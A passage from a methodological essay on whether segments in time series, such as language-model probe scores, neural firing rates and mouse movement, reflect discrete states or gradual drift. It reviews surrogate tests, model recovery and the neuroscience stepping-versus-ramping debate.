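Theiler and colleagues' *amplitude-adjusted* surrogates address this problem for correlated noise. The algorithm replaces the scores with Gaussian values in the same rank order, randomises the phases, and puts the original scores back in the new rank order. The surrogates keep the same set of values and roughly the same correlations, so a real series that differs from them is more than linear noise measured on a distorted scale. For short, strongly correlated series, the method weakens the correlations slightly,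 and *Surrogate time series* gives an iterative correction.

### What a difference from linear surrogates means

Autoregressive and phase-randomised surrogates assume that the statistics of the series stay the same over time. A real series can differ from them because it has discrete states or because its mean or variability changes slowly. The Fourier transform also treats the series as if it repeated, so a ramp gains a sudden drop from its last value back to its first. Randomising the phases spreads this false edge through the surrogates.

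Matsui, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *System identification and surrogate data analyses imply approximate Gaussianity and non-stationarity*, using brain scans that two analyses could distinguish from phase-randomised surrogates. They fitted a linear model to the scans and built new surrogates by shuffling its prediction errors in blocks instead of single time points. With blocks longer than 72 seconds, the surrogates no longer differed significantly from the scans, so slow changes in the statistics were enough to explain the original difference. Probe scores that merely became more variable towards the end of an answer could also differ from phase-randomised surrogates.

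For series with trends, *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes *small-shuffle* surrogates, a modified form of random shuffling. Moving each value only a short distance preserves the trend but destroys the order of neighbouring values. These surrogates test for short-range structure on top of a trend, but they can't distinguish plateaus from drift because they keep both.

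Recordings with many channels need surrogates that also preserve the relationships between channels. For neurons recorded under several experimental conditions, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, developed a method that preserves the covariances across neurons, across conditions and across time, but not the interactions among them. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used 1,000 such surrogates to check whether rotating patterns of brain activity were a by-product of smooth responses. In a language model, activation coordinates, prompts and tokens would correspond to neurons, conditions and time.

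### Segmenting simulated drift

The most direct test of plateaus uses drift as the null hypothesis. The analyst fits a model with drift and correlated noise but no jumps, simulates many series from it, and segments each one with the same settings used on the real scores. If the simulated series produce segments as long and distinct as the original ones, the original segments aren't evidence of plateaus.

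The number of segments alone can be a poor statistic. The straight rise in the earlier example gives about four flat segments, so finding four in the real scores would not be evidence that the segments are real. A more useful statistic is how much better the flat segments fit than the drift does, compared with the same figure in the simulations.

The result depends on the drift model. If the real scores follow a curve and the simulations follow straight lines, a difference may only show that the drift bends. Fitting the model to the real data creates a bias in the other direction. As *Surrogate time series* explains, the data are then by construction a very likely outcome of the model. The simulations scatter around the data, which makes the null hypothesis harder to reject.

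### Varying the strength of the prior

A sweep varies the strength of the persistence prior while keeping the data and the rest of the model fixed. If segments get steadily longer as the prior gets stronger, the prior largely determines their length. If the same boundaries appear across a wide range of settings, the prior probably didn't create them.

For a hidden Markov model with two states, a natural place to start the sweep is a self-transition probability of 0.5, where the model has no preference for staying in its current state. The probability has to stay fixed during each fit, because if the algorithm re-estimates it, the sweep changes only its initial value.

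Drift can also produce stable boundaries, because slowly rising scores stay on one side of a cutoff for a long time. The width of the penalty range over which the boundaries stay stable gives some evidence of whether the steps are real, since four real steps would remain at higher penalties than the four pieces of the earlier ramp.

A sweep is uninformative if the prior is tiny compared with the data at every setting. Suppose a sticky model is fitted to data with 100,000 transitions out of one state, 90,000 of them self-transitions, and the other prior weight, α, is 2. Raising κ from 1 to 1,000 changes the estimated self-transition probability from 0.900 to 0.901. The segments would barely change, whether the persistence came from discrete states, drift or correlated noise. Raising the estimate to 0.95 would take a κ of about 100,000. An analyst who reports a sweep should therefore state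 κ as a share of the observed transitions.

Observations with many coordinates cause the same problem even when κ is large. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, the evidence from a single token outweighed the switching penalty, so varying $p$ would hardly affect the segments.

### Predicting held-out data

Another test of plateaus is to compare the discrete model with a continuous one on held-out answers. *On the Relation of State Space Models and Hidden Markov Models* (2026) explains that the hidden state is one of a finite set in a hidden Markov model but continuous in a classical *state-space model*.

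For a single probe score, an analyst can closely match the discrete and continuous models. The discrete model has two levels, one self-transition probability $p$, and one noise variance. The continuous model has a mean, a coefficient $\phi$, a variance for the shocks that move its level, and a noise variance. Both have four parameters, and with $\phi=2p-1$ they can produce the same autocorrelation. If the discrete model then predicts new answers better, the likely reason is that the hidden level takes only two values.

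Whole activations are harder, because either kind of model can imitate the other. According to *Reduced-Rank Hidden Markov Models* (2009), a hidden Markov model can approximate smooth motion by covering the space with a very large number of narrow states. Switching linear dynamical systems, which give each state its own linear rules, need fewer states to do this. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025) describes a recurrent version, in which the switching depends on the current position, that approximates many smooth nonlinear systems by joining linear pieces.

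A single linear system is therefore too weak a baseline. A switching model can beat it on held-out data just because the true dynamics are nonlinear. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that the recurrent version of the switching model often produces unnatural artefacts when it represents nonlinear dynamics with discrete switches.

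More flexible dynamics can hide real switches. *Collapsed Amortized Variational Inference for Switching Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that a model with linear dynamics may need many discrete states, while one with a very flexible neural network may not use its discrete states. Comparing several continuous models of increasing flexibility is therefore more informative than choosing one. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how flexible a model is.

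The analyst should hold out whole answers rather than scattered tokens, because correlated noise lets a model predict a missing token's score from the scores of its neighbours.

Even a fair prediction test can favour the wrong model. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* retells an example in which a simulated agent learns which option is better, and then the good and bad options swap. One model of the agent repeats its previous choice, while another repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure. The repeating model fits better because successive choices resemble each other, but it does not use reward, so simulations from it never produce the reversal that defines the task.

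A sticky model could outperform other models in the same way, by predicting that the next score will be close to the last. Comparing whole answers simulated from the fitted model with real answers guards against this. The simulated answers should have roughly the same run lengths, levels and sharpness of transitions as the real ones.

### Recovering a known truth

These comparisons are useful only if the method can distinguish drift from states. *Model recovery* checks this by simulating data from every candidate model, fitting all the candidates to each simulated series, and counting how often each one fits best. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends simulating with parameters close to those fitted to the real data, because models that are easy to tell apart at low noise can be indistinguishable at higher noise.

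It gives an example with five models of how people choose between two options. Model comparison always selected the simplest model when that model had generated the data, but also selected it for much of the data from the other models. When the simplest model was selected, there was therefore only a 54% chance that it was the true source. The most complex model was selected for just 30% of its own data, but when it was selected, there was a 97% chance that it was the true source. The 54% and 97% figures assume that all five models are equally likely beforehand.

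The same applies to discrete states. If a hidden Markov model wins on 95% of datasets simulated with switching and 60% of those simulated with drift, a win on the real data multiplies the odds of switching over drift by only about 1.6. If it wins on just 5% of the drift datasets, the factor is 19.

Recovery can also correct a biased criterion. In this example, one signal rises steadily by three noise standard deviations over 400 tokens, and the other has four real steps, each 0.75 standard deviations above the last. The noise is independent in both. The table gives the average BIC costs (lower is better) of a straight line and a four-step staircase, leaving out the misfit due to noise.

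| True signal | Cost of line | Cost of staircase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 9.0 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Four steps | 17.8 | 24.0 | 6.2 |

BIC prefers the line in both cases, because 400 noisy scores don't justify the staircase's extra parameters. Even when the staircase is the correct model, its steps would have to be about one standard deviation high for it to tie with the line. But noise typically changes the difference between the two BIC values by only about 4, so a cutoff near 15 would separate the two kinds of data most of the time. The analyst would have to simulate both kinds to find this cutoff.

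A good recovery test also measures errors in the segment boundaries. *Probabilistic Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems for Robust Discovery of Latent Neural Dynamics* (2024) tested four models on NASCAR, a synthetic system whose true switches are known. The proposed model combines several linear systems in proportions that can vary over time. Its mean squared error in recovering the switches was 0.0073, compared with 0.0129 for a standard switching model and 0.0132 for the recurrent version. The results varied considerably between runs, but they give no reason to assume that a model built around discrete switches will locate real switches best.

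### Events outside the fit

Segments are more convincing when their boundaries line up with something that played no part in the fit, such as a tool call, a change of speaker or a person's annotation. This alignment is evidence of a real change at the boundary, though the change may be gradual.

Chance agreement between boundaries and sentence endings is easy to underestimate. Suppose an algorithm places three boundaries in a 400-token answer with 20 well-spaced sentence endings, and the analyst counts any boundary within five tokens of an ending as a match. Each ending then covers 11 positions, so the 20 endings cover 220 of the 400. Three random boundaries would all match about 17% of the time. With a tolerance of one token, that falls to about 0.3%.

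A suitable surrogate shifts the whole segmentation along the answer by a random distance, wrapping whatever runs off the end back to the beginning. This preserves the segment lengths and the spacing of the events, and destroys only the alignment between segments and events.

Agreement between repeated analyses is weaker evidence that the structure is in the data. *The psychological correlates of distinct neural states occurring during wakeful rest* fitted a hidden Markov model with seven states to brain scans ten times and got the same states each time. This shows that the states didn't depend on where the fitting started, but the model could also divide a smooth continuum the same way ten times. The study also compared the states with behaviour, which is a more independent check.

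### Interventions timed by the segments

To test control, a researcher has to change the system. She could add a vector to a language model's activations at a chosen token and see what the model writes next. If the segments correspond to different internal states, the same intervention may have different effects in "high" and "low" segments.

A researcher can restore the exact text up to any token and sample many new continuations, half with the intervention and half without. Using the original answer as the unmodified comparison would bias the result, because the usual hidden Markov algorithms label a token partly from later scores. Choosing tokens by their labels therefore also selects for what came later in that answer.

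Tokens in a high segment also have higher scores on average, so the effect might depend on the score instead of the segment. One control is to compare tokens with the same score in different segments, such as a low-scoring token in the middle of a high segment and an equally low-scoring one in a low segment. If the intervention affects them differently, something beyond the current score matters, though it could be a slowly drifting level instead of a discrete segment.

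The researcher could then measure the effect at several distances from each boundary. If the states are discrete, the effect should stay roughly constant within a segment and jump at its edge, whereas a drifting quantity should usually produce a gradual change. A jump isn't conclusive, though, because a continuous quantity can control an all-or-nothing decision. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, the character count rose smoothly and changing it altered whether the model started a new line, so an intervention can show that a variable matters without showing that it is discrete.

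### The tests applied to four clean blocks

Suppose an analysis has divided a 400-token answer into four alternating blocks of low and high deception scores. The table shows the result expected from each test under four explanations of these blocks. "Difference" means the real series differs from the artificial ones.

| Test | What it can support | Independent noise | Correlated noise | Slow drift | Discrete states |
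|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled scores | Correlation | No difference | Difference | Difference | Difference |
| Phase-randomised or autoregressive surrogates | More than stable linear correlation | No difference | No difference | Difference possible | Difference, given enough data |
| Segmenting simulated drift | Plateaus | No difference | No difference if the simulations include the correlation | No difference | Better fit by flat segments than in the simulations |
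| Weakening the prior | Segments not created by the prior | Blocks break up quickly | Blocks break up gradually | Number of blocks changes with the setting | Same blocks over a wide range |
| Held-out prediction | Plateaus | Neither model beats a constant level | Continuous model wins | Continuous model wins | Discrete model wins |
| Outside events | Real changes at boundaries | Chance agreement | Chance agreement, unless the events affect the scores | Loose agreement possible | Close agreement if the events accompany switches |
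| Timed interventions | Control | No dependence on the block | No dependence, unless the fluctuations affect behaviour | Gradual change in effect, if the drifting quantity matters | Jump in effect at boundaries, if the state matters |

The outcomes assume that each test has enough data and a suitable rival model. Model recovery isn't in the table because it measures how often the other tests are wrong. Independent noise is already an implausible explanation for blocks this long, so the most useful tests are those that distinguish slow drift from discrete states.

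If the seven tests are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, running all of them will give at least one false positive about 30% of the time. Theiler and colleagues recommend counting the tests and making the significance threshold stricter accordingly.

### When a test finds nothing

A test can fail to detect discrete states because there are none or because it has too little power. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* shows how power depends on the amount of data. Patterns in the full population of neurons differed significantly from the surrogates, but the difference lost significance when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match their smaller sets of muscle and movement signals, even though the neurons themselves hadn't changed.

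A poor choice of measurement can have the same effect. Theiler and colleagues analysed simulated data from an equation known to be chaotic, and therefore nonlinear. They found no convincing evidence of nonlinearity when they used very closely spaced samples and an unsuitable reconstruction. When they used the same number of samples, 4,096, but spaced them 30 times further apart and used a better algorithm, the evidence was extremely strong. Adjacent tokens can be similarly redundant, so a 400-token answer may contain far fewer than 400 independent pieces of evidence.

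A negative result is most useful with an estimate of what the test could have detected. The analyst can add steps of known height to simulated drift, run the same test, and report the smallest steps it reliably detects. If the test would usually miss steps as large as those between the four blocks, its failure to detect them is only weak evidence against them.

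## Steps or ramps in single neurons during decisions

Since 2015, neuroscientists have argued over whether certain neurons change their firing rate gradually or in one jump while a monkey makes a decision. Both sides analysed the same recordings, and much of their disagreement depended on small choices in the models they fitted.

The neurons are in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. In the standard task, a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots, some of which drift together to one side, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. One target lies in the neuron's response field, the part of the screen it responds to. Averaged over many trials, the firing rate ramps up before the monkey chooses that target and down before it chooses the other, and the ramp is steeper when the motion is stronger. Many researchers took the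 ramp to be a running total of the evidence and modelled it as *drift-diffusion*, a random walk with a steady trend that stops when it reaches a bound.

### Why an average can't settle the question

Suppose that the firing rate doesn't ramp at all. It starts each trial at $r_0$ and jumps once, at a random time, to a high rate $r_1$ or a low rate $r_2$. If $F(t)$ is the share of trials that have jumped by time $t$, and $q$ is the share of jumps that go up, the average rate is

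$$\bar r(t)=r_0+F(t)\,\big[q(r_1-r_0)+(1-q)(r_2-r_0)\big]$$

When the jumps are spread evenly over half a second, $F(t)$ is a straight line, so the average is a ramp. Its slope depends on the strength of the evidence. With $r_0 = 15$, $r_1 = 30$ and $r_2 = 5$ spikes per second, the average rises by 12.5 spikes per second if strong motion sends 90% of the jumps upwards, and by 2.5 if weak motion sends half of them upwards. The average therefore looks like accumulating evidence, even though each trial contains a single instantaneous jump.

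Single trials preserve the difference, but they contain very few spikes. Imagine a rate that goes from 10 to 30 spikes per second over half a second, either in a straight line or in one jump at the midpoint. Both versions produce 10 spikes on average. If spikes follow a Poisson process, in which they occur independently given the rate, and the true rate is the step $s(t)$ rather than the ramp $r(t)$, the expected evidence for the step is

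$$\int\Big[s\log\frac{s}{r}-s+r\Big]dt\approx 0.45\text{ nats}$$

One trial thus gives odds of only about 1.6 to 1, even if the analyst knows when the jump would come. In real recordings the analyst doesn't know this, and so has to consider every possible path of the hidden rate and combine evidence from many trials.

### Two models of a spike train

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, did this for 40 LIP neurons whose average responses ramped. In their ramping model, a hidden level $x$ follows a random walk:

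$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\beta_c+\varepsilon_t$$

The drift $\beta_c$ depends on the strength and direction of the motion, and $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise. The firing rate rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches an upper bound, then stays constant for the rest of the trial. In the stepping model, the rate starts at an intermediate value, jumps at most once to a high or low value, and stays there. The motion affects when the rate jumps and whether it jumps up or down.

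Latimer and colleagues compared the models using the *deviance information criterion* (DIC). Deviance is minus twice the log likelihood. The DIC averages it over the posterior distribution of the model's parameters and adds a penalty for complexity, so lower values are better. The stepping model had the lower DIC for 31 of the 40 neurons. Analysts commonly treat a difference above 10 as strong support, and differences that large favored the stepping model in 25 neurons and the ramping model in 6.

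The stepping model also did better on two summaries it hadn't been fitted to. It explained 94% of the variation in the average firing rates, compared with 78% for the ramping model. It explained 40% of the variation in the across-trial variance of the spike counts, which the ramping model predicted worse than a constant would have. The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than the spike count did, although the model had no access to the choices.

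When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials by the inferred time of the jump, the average rate was flat before and after it. This is weak evidence for a jump, because picking the moment in each trial when the spikes most resemble a jump will put some kind of jump into the average, whatever the true rate did. They acknowledged that the alignment alone couldn't rule out ramps, and relied on the DIC instead.

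### The data window and the missing low plateau

Shadlen, Kiani and eight other researchers who had worked on evidence accumulation objected in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016) that most of each recording came from outside the period in which the monkey was deciding. They estimated that the monkey accumulated evidence for about 70 to 310 milliseconds, but the trials lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. A short ramp in a long recording looks much like a step. The monkey could also have started accumulating at a different time on each trial. The stepping model let the time of the step vary, but the ramping model had to start its drift at the same time on every trial.

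They also pointed to an experiment in which a sequence of shapes replaced the dots, each shape carrying a known amount of evidence. The firing rate changed by a graded amount after every shape, and the average effect didn't shrink for later shapes. If each neuron stepped only once, it should have shrunk, because on many trials the neuron would already have stepped. For that task, this is strong evidence against a single all-or-nothing step, and it doesn't depend on fitting either model.

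In their *Response to Comment*, Latimer and colleagues (2016) replied that these points concerned extrapolations they had never made. They said they had found only that, for most of the neurons, stepping described the spike trains better statistically than diffusion to a bound did. That narrower claim is correct for the two models they fitted. But the original title referred to discrete steps in the spike trains themselves, and showing that stepping fits better than one particular ramp doesn't establish that those steps exist.

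The particular ramp mattered a great deal. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, noticed that the ramping model had an upper plateau but no lower one. When the motion favoured the other target, $x$ kept drifting down to large negative values, which the model converted to a firing rate near zero. The real neurons fell to about 10 spikes per second on average and stayed there. If a model predicts 0.1 spikes per second where the true rate is 10, each late spike costs it log 100, or 4.6 nats. On the deviance scale that is 9.2, so one spike can nearly produce a difference that counts as strong support. (The silences between spikes give some of this back.)

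Zylberberg and Shadlen tested the explanation by simulating drift-diffusion data and analysing them with the original code. The code classified data from the ramping model, exactly as published, as ramping, with one exception. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates and changed nothing else, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, although every simulated neuron still ramped.

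The real neurons also fit this explanation. The table combines counts for the original 40 neurons with counts for 16 neurons from an earlier experiment, in which the monkeys answered as soon as they were ready.

| Neurons | Better fit by steps | Better fit by ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Original 40 | 31 | 9 |
| – low state below 2 spikes per second | 4 | 5 |
| – low state above 2 spikes per second | 27 | 4 |
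| Earlier experiment, 16 neurons | 12 | 4 |
| – same 16, after thinning out spikes | 8 | 8 |

For the last row, Zylberberg and Shadlen randomly deleted spikes from each neuron at its low-state firing rate, which removed most of the low plateau but kept the response's time course. Shadlen and colleagues had separately objected that only 10 of these 16 neurons showed the kind of ramping in dispute, and that the diffusion model already fit 4 of those 10 better.

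The same flaw explains why the ramping model failed to predict the variance. The fitted model had no low plateau, so it produced a plateau in the average rate by sending more than a fifth of trials with strong opposing motion to the upper bound. Mixing very high and very low rates made the simulated variance grow over time, while the real variance fell.

Both models therefore assumed persistence, but only the stepping model could hold a rate at a low, non-zero level. Nobody in the dispute doubted that LIP neurons can hold a steady rate after a decision. The stepping model did better in the comparison largely because it could describe that period, so the result can't show how the rate changed while the monkey was deciding.

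### Fragile rankings and a better ramp

Errors much smaller than a missing plateau can also reverse a ranking. Chandrasekaran, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2018), in *Brittleness in model selection analysis of single neuron firing rates*, simulated neurons that followed the core idea of one theory of decision-making but departed from the fitted models in minor ways. The spike counts had a slightly different distribution, a second signal was mixed in, or the parameters drifted during the recording. Each change could make the wrong theory rank higher. Responses in macaque cortex have features that suggest comparisons on real data may have the same problems.

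Model recovery tests can establish less when the simulated data share the fitted model's assumptions. Latimer and colleagues' ramping model passed such a test because the simulated neurons, like the fitted model, fell silent on downward trials. A recovery test therefore has to include simulations that break the models' assumptions in the ways real data probably do.

Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, revised the models in two stages. They first allowed non-Poisson spike counts in both models, and the stepping model still described more neurons than the ramping model. They then gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and let its firing rate level off as $x$ increased, after which it described roughly as many neurons as the stepping model. The stepping model's earlier advantage therefore depended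 on the shape assumed for the ramp.

However, the improved model could fit many of the neurons only with very noisy random walks. With enough noise, a random walk can reach the bound within a few time bins, which makes the firing rate hard to distinguish from a step. Zoltowski and colleagues concluded that the two descriptions may be less distinct than their names imply. For these neurons, how quickly the rate changes is more informative than which model fits better.

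Simulations in the supplement to *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain* indicate that even a fair comparison needs a lot of data. With ideal Poisson spikes, a rate of 20 spikes per second and 40 trials, the analysis identified the true model 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reaching 80% took about 160 trials, or about 320 with the more variable spiking of real neurons. The recordings under study had a median of about 53 usable trials per session. As the random walk became noisier, the analysis still classified true steps correctly but increasingly classified ramps as steps. In a small, noisy dataset, finding that most neurons step is therefore weaker evidence than finding that most ramp.

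### A dopamine signal that looked like both

Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues (2021), in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity...*, found the same ambiguity in mice. In most experiments, the mice earned juice by waiting at least 3.3 seconds after a cue before licking a spout. An optical fibre measured fluorescence from dopamine neurons, which increases when the neurons are active. On average, the signal ramped up for seconds before the lick, steeply before early licks and slowly before late ones. But when the researchers fitted a ramp and a step to each trial, each was the better fit in about half of the trials.

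They then tested three predictions that differ for steps and ramps. The first is about when the signal crosses a threshold. If a ramp starts at the cue and always reaches the same height at the lick, it reaches half that height halfway through the wait and 80% of it after 80% of the wait. The slope relating crossing time to lick time should therefore increase with the threshold. A step crosses every threshold between its two levels at once, so its slope should stay the same. Across 12 mice, the slopes were 0.46, 0.70 and 0.82 for low, middle and high thresholds. The increase favours ramps, but noise could contribute to it, because chance fluctuations often cross a low threshold well before any step.

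The second prediction is that if the trials contain steps, aligning them by the fitted step times should produce a step in the average. Hamilos and colleagues instead found a brief transient on top of a continuing ramp. They attributed the transient mainly to small movements of the animal, although selecting the sharpest change in each trial could also have produced one. Because this kind of selection tends to create steps, the remaining ramp is good evidence against steps in the trials.

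The third is about variance. For a step of height $h$ that a share $p$ of trials have already made, the variance across trials is

$$h^2p(1-p)$$

If single neurons step, the variance across trials should be zero before any trial has stepped, largest when half have, and zero again once all have. But among trials with similar lick times, the measured variance fell throughout the wait and was lowest at the lick. Ramps that start at different levels and converge on the same level would produce that pattern.

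These results make a gradual signal much more likely than the even split between trials suggests. They don't show that each dopamine neuron ramps, because the fibre collects light from many neurons at once. If those neurons step at different times, their summed signal ramps, just as an average over trials does when the step times vary.

Hamilos and colleagues also tested whether the dopamine neurons influence the timing of the lick. Stimulating the neurons made the mice lick earlier, by a median of 0.22 seconds relative to control animals, and inhibiting them made the mice lick 0.19 seconds later. This supports the idea that the neurons influence timing, regardless of whether the signal in single neurons is a ramp or a series of steps.

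### Learning the dynamics instead of choosing them

Another way out of the dispute is to stop choosing between two fixed models. Genkin, Hughes and Engel (2021), in *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories*, describe the hidden level $x$ as a ball rolling over a landscape $\Phi(x)$ while random forces push it around:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-D\frac{d\Phi}{dx}+\sqrt{2D}\,\xi(t)$$

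Here $\xi(t)$ is random noise and $D$ sets its strength. A straight slope makes the ball roll gradually towards one choice, which gives a ramp. With a barrier on each side of the starting point, the ball stays between them until noise pushes it over one, which gives a step. The method estimates the shape of the landscape from the spikes, so the result can be a ramp, a step or something else.

Genkin and colleagues generated spikes from a ramping landscape and a stepping landscape, with realistic firing rates and decision times. The method recovered the right shape in both cases from 200 trials when it was given the correct noise strength and starting distribution, and it was more accurate with 1,600 trials.

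The method worked only when the analysis correctly described how trials begin and end. In the simulated task, each trial stopped when $x$ reached one of the two choices. When Genkin and colleagues left that rule out of the analysis, a large barrier appeared near one end of the landscape, although the true landscape was a straight slope. Treating the ends as walls instead of exits produced a smaller false barrier. This method uses barriers to distinguish steps from ramps, so a flexible model can also create evidence of discrete states if it makes a wrong assumption about the recording.

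Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, applied the approach to recordings from two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares. The recordings came from the dorsal premotor cortex, which is involved in planning arm movements, and the fit converged for 184 of 216 neurons. Each neuron had its own *tuning function*, a curve relating its firing rate to $x$. The landscapes were very similar across neurons, with average correlations of 0.86 and 0.88 in the two animals.

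In those landscapes, the hidden level moved smoothly down a nearly straight slope from the starting point to the correct choice, but had to cross a single barrier to reach the wrong one. This matched neither of the two original models. For easier checkerboards, the slope was steeper and the barrier higher, which fits the monkeys' faster and more accurate answers.

Neurons that share these dynamics can have very different firing patterns because their tuning functions differ. A neuron whose rate rises evenly with $x$ will ramp, while one whose rate rises sharply over a narrow range of $x$ will seem to step as $x$ passes through that range. A probe's probability scale has the same effect when it turns a steady rise into two plateaus. So a real, repeatable step in one neuron's firing rate doesn't establish that the system driving it has discrete states.

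### Recording many neurons at once

With simultaneous recordings, researchers can average over neurons within one trial instead of over trials. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, did this in LIP, the area where the dispute began. In an assessment published with the paper, the journal eLife described it as convincing evidence that the population's activity on single trials encodes the decision variable of the drift-diffusion model. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in the commentary *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, reach a similar view and compare the problem to the difficulty of understanding a flock's turn by watching one bird.

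For the population in this kind of task, that largely settles the dispute in favour of gradual accumulation. It also rules out the simplest version of stepping, in which each neuron jumps independently at its own time. Suppose 100 neurons do this. At the moment when half of them have jumped on average, the share that has jumped on a particular trial varies with a standard deviation of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

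The population would then follow almost the same ramp on every trial, whereas the decision variable in drift-diffusion takes a different random path each time. The neurons must share a signal that varies from trial to trial.

Individual neurons could still step. If the shared signal raised or lowered each neuron's chance of stepping, the number of neurons that had stepped would follow the signal closely, and the total would look gradual. Latimer and colleagues noted a similar possibility in 2015, that a population could ramp because its neurons step at different times. The graded responses to shapes are evidence against stepping, but the question remains open for single LIP neurons in the moving-dots task.

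It is also uncertain how far the LIP result extends to other tasks. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) note that most of the evidence comes from tasks in which the animal reports its choice with a single eye movement. They trained monkeys to make one eye movement when they had finished deciding and another later to report the answer, and describe distinct but coordinated representations in the parietal cortex.

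Gradual and abrupt changes can also occur in the same decision. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, recorded from the frontal cortex and striatum of 12 rats, with an average of 318 neurons per probe in each session. The rats heard clicks from the left and right and earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. A neural network learned how the population's hidden state $z$ moves:

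$$\dot z=F(z,u)+\eta$$

The input $u$ represents the clicks and $\eta$ is noise. Setting $u$ to zero shows how the state would move without clicks, and subtracting this from the full motion gives the effect of the clicks.

Early in a trial, the clicks drove most of the state's motion. Later, the state moved mainly under its own dynamics and in a sharply different direction. Luo and colleagues found this change consistently across rats and sessions, and a two-dimensional state fitted significantly better than a one-dimensional one in 21 of 27 sessions. The network had no built-in switch between two regimes, so a persistence prior doesn't explain the change. The two directions also suggest how one process could produce both ramping and stepping neurons. A neuron that follows the first direction would ramp as evidence accumulates, and one that follows the second would change abruptly when the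 state turns.

Luo and colleagues proposed that the turn is the moment when the rat commits to a choice. To estimate when this happens on each trial, they fitted a simpler model that accumulates evidence and then switches at commitment. That model assumes a switch, so the times it infers need an independent check against the rat's behaviour. If the rat has committed, later clicks should not affect its choice. When they aligned the clicks to the inferred commitment times, only the clicks before commitment influenced the choice. The commitment times varied widely from trial to trial and weren't tied to the start of the sound or to the response, so a general tendency to ignore late clicks is unlikely to explain this result.

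## Hidden Markov segmentation of behaviour and brain recordings

Luo and colleagues could check their inferred commitment times against the rats' choices. Neuroscientists routinely use hidden Markov models to divide the movements of a mouse exploring an empty arena into discrete actions, but the mouse makes no such choices to check the results against. They use the same models to look for strategies in animals' decisions and for states in brain recordings. The results are often good evidence that something persists, but weaker evidence that it comes in discrete states.

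### Syllables in mouse movement

MoSeq (Motion Sequencing) divides an animal's movement into brief, repeated actions called *syllables*, such as a dart, a pause or a rear (standing on the hind legs). Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues developed it in *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior* (2015), using recordings of mice in a circular arena. A depth camera above the arena measured the height of the mouse's body at each point, and the researchers reduced each frame to ten numbers describing the animal's posture.

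In an ordinary hidden Markov model, each state would have its own typical posture. MoSeq uses an *autoregressive* version, in which each state $k$ has its own rule for how the posture $x_t$ changes from one frame to the next:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+A_kx_t+b_k+e_t$$

The matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$ define the rule, and $e_t$ is Gaussian noise. The posture can therefore change throughout a syllable, as long as the same linear rule describes the movement. A boundary marks a switch to a different rule.

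Before fitting their hidden Markov model, Wiltschko and colleagues looked for a natural timescale in the recordings. A change-point algorithm found blocks with a mean duration of 358 milliseconds, and the autocorrelation of the posture decayed with a time constant of about 340 milliseconds. They then tuned the model to find syllables at that timescale.

Neither measurement shows that the movement consists of discrete blocks. Correlated noise also has an autocorrelation time, and a change-point algorithm can cut drift into blocks. The block durations also had a standard deviation of 495 milliseconds, which is larger than their mean. They were therefore less regular than if each block had a constant chance of ending, which would make the standard deviation and the mean about equal.

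A surrogate test gives better evidence. Wiltschko and colleagues generated synthetic recordings with the same correlations across postures and over time as the real ones, but without syllables. The model found no well-separated syllables in them. In the real recordings, the movements in each syllable fitted that syllable's rule better than any other rule. Linear correlated noise therefore can't explain the distinct syllables, although smooth nonlinear movement still might.

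The model also predicted held-out recordings better than the alternatives. But the only alternative that described continuous movement without discrete states or clusters was a single linear rule, which is too weak a baseline for the movement of a jointed animal.

Syllables can be useful even if some of their boundaries are arbitrary. When Wiltschko and colleagues exposed mice to a fox odour, the animals froze, but the model could describe this without new syllables. The most common sequence of three freezing syllables occurred 716 times in 300 minutes, compared with 17 times in 480 minutes without the odour. This 67-fold increase in rate would be a real difference in behaviour whether freezing is a discrete state or one end of a continuum.

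### How analysts choose a syllable's duration

The original MoSeq needs a depth camera. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to ordinary video, in which a neural network marks *keypoints* such as the nose, the ears and points along the spine. These marks jitter even when the mouse is still, and the original model wrongly labelled the jitter as changes of syllable. When several cameras filmed the same body part, the marks showed the same overall movement but different fast fluctuations, which confirmed that the jitter was an error.

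Smoothing the keypoints removed the jitter but also blurred the real transitions. As in the speech recordings, improving the observation model worked better. Weinreb and colleagues used a switching linear dynamical system that estimates the true posture separately from the error in each keypoint. Its boundaries matched sudden changes in posture more closely than the original model's did, even when the original model received filtered keypoints.

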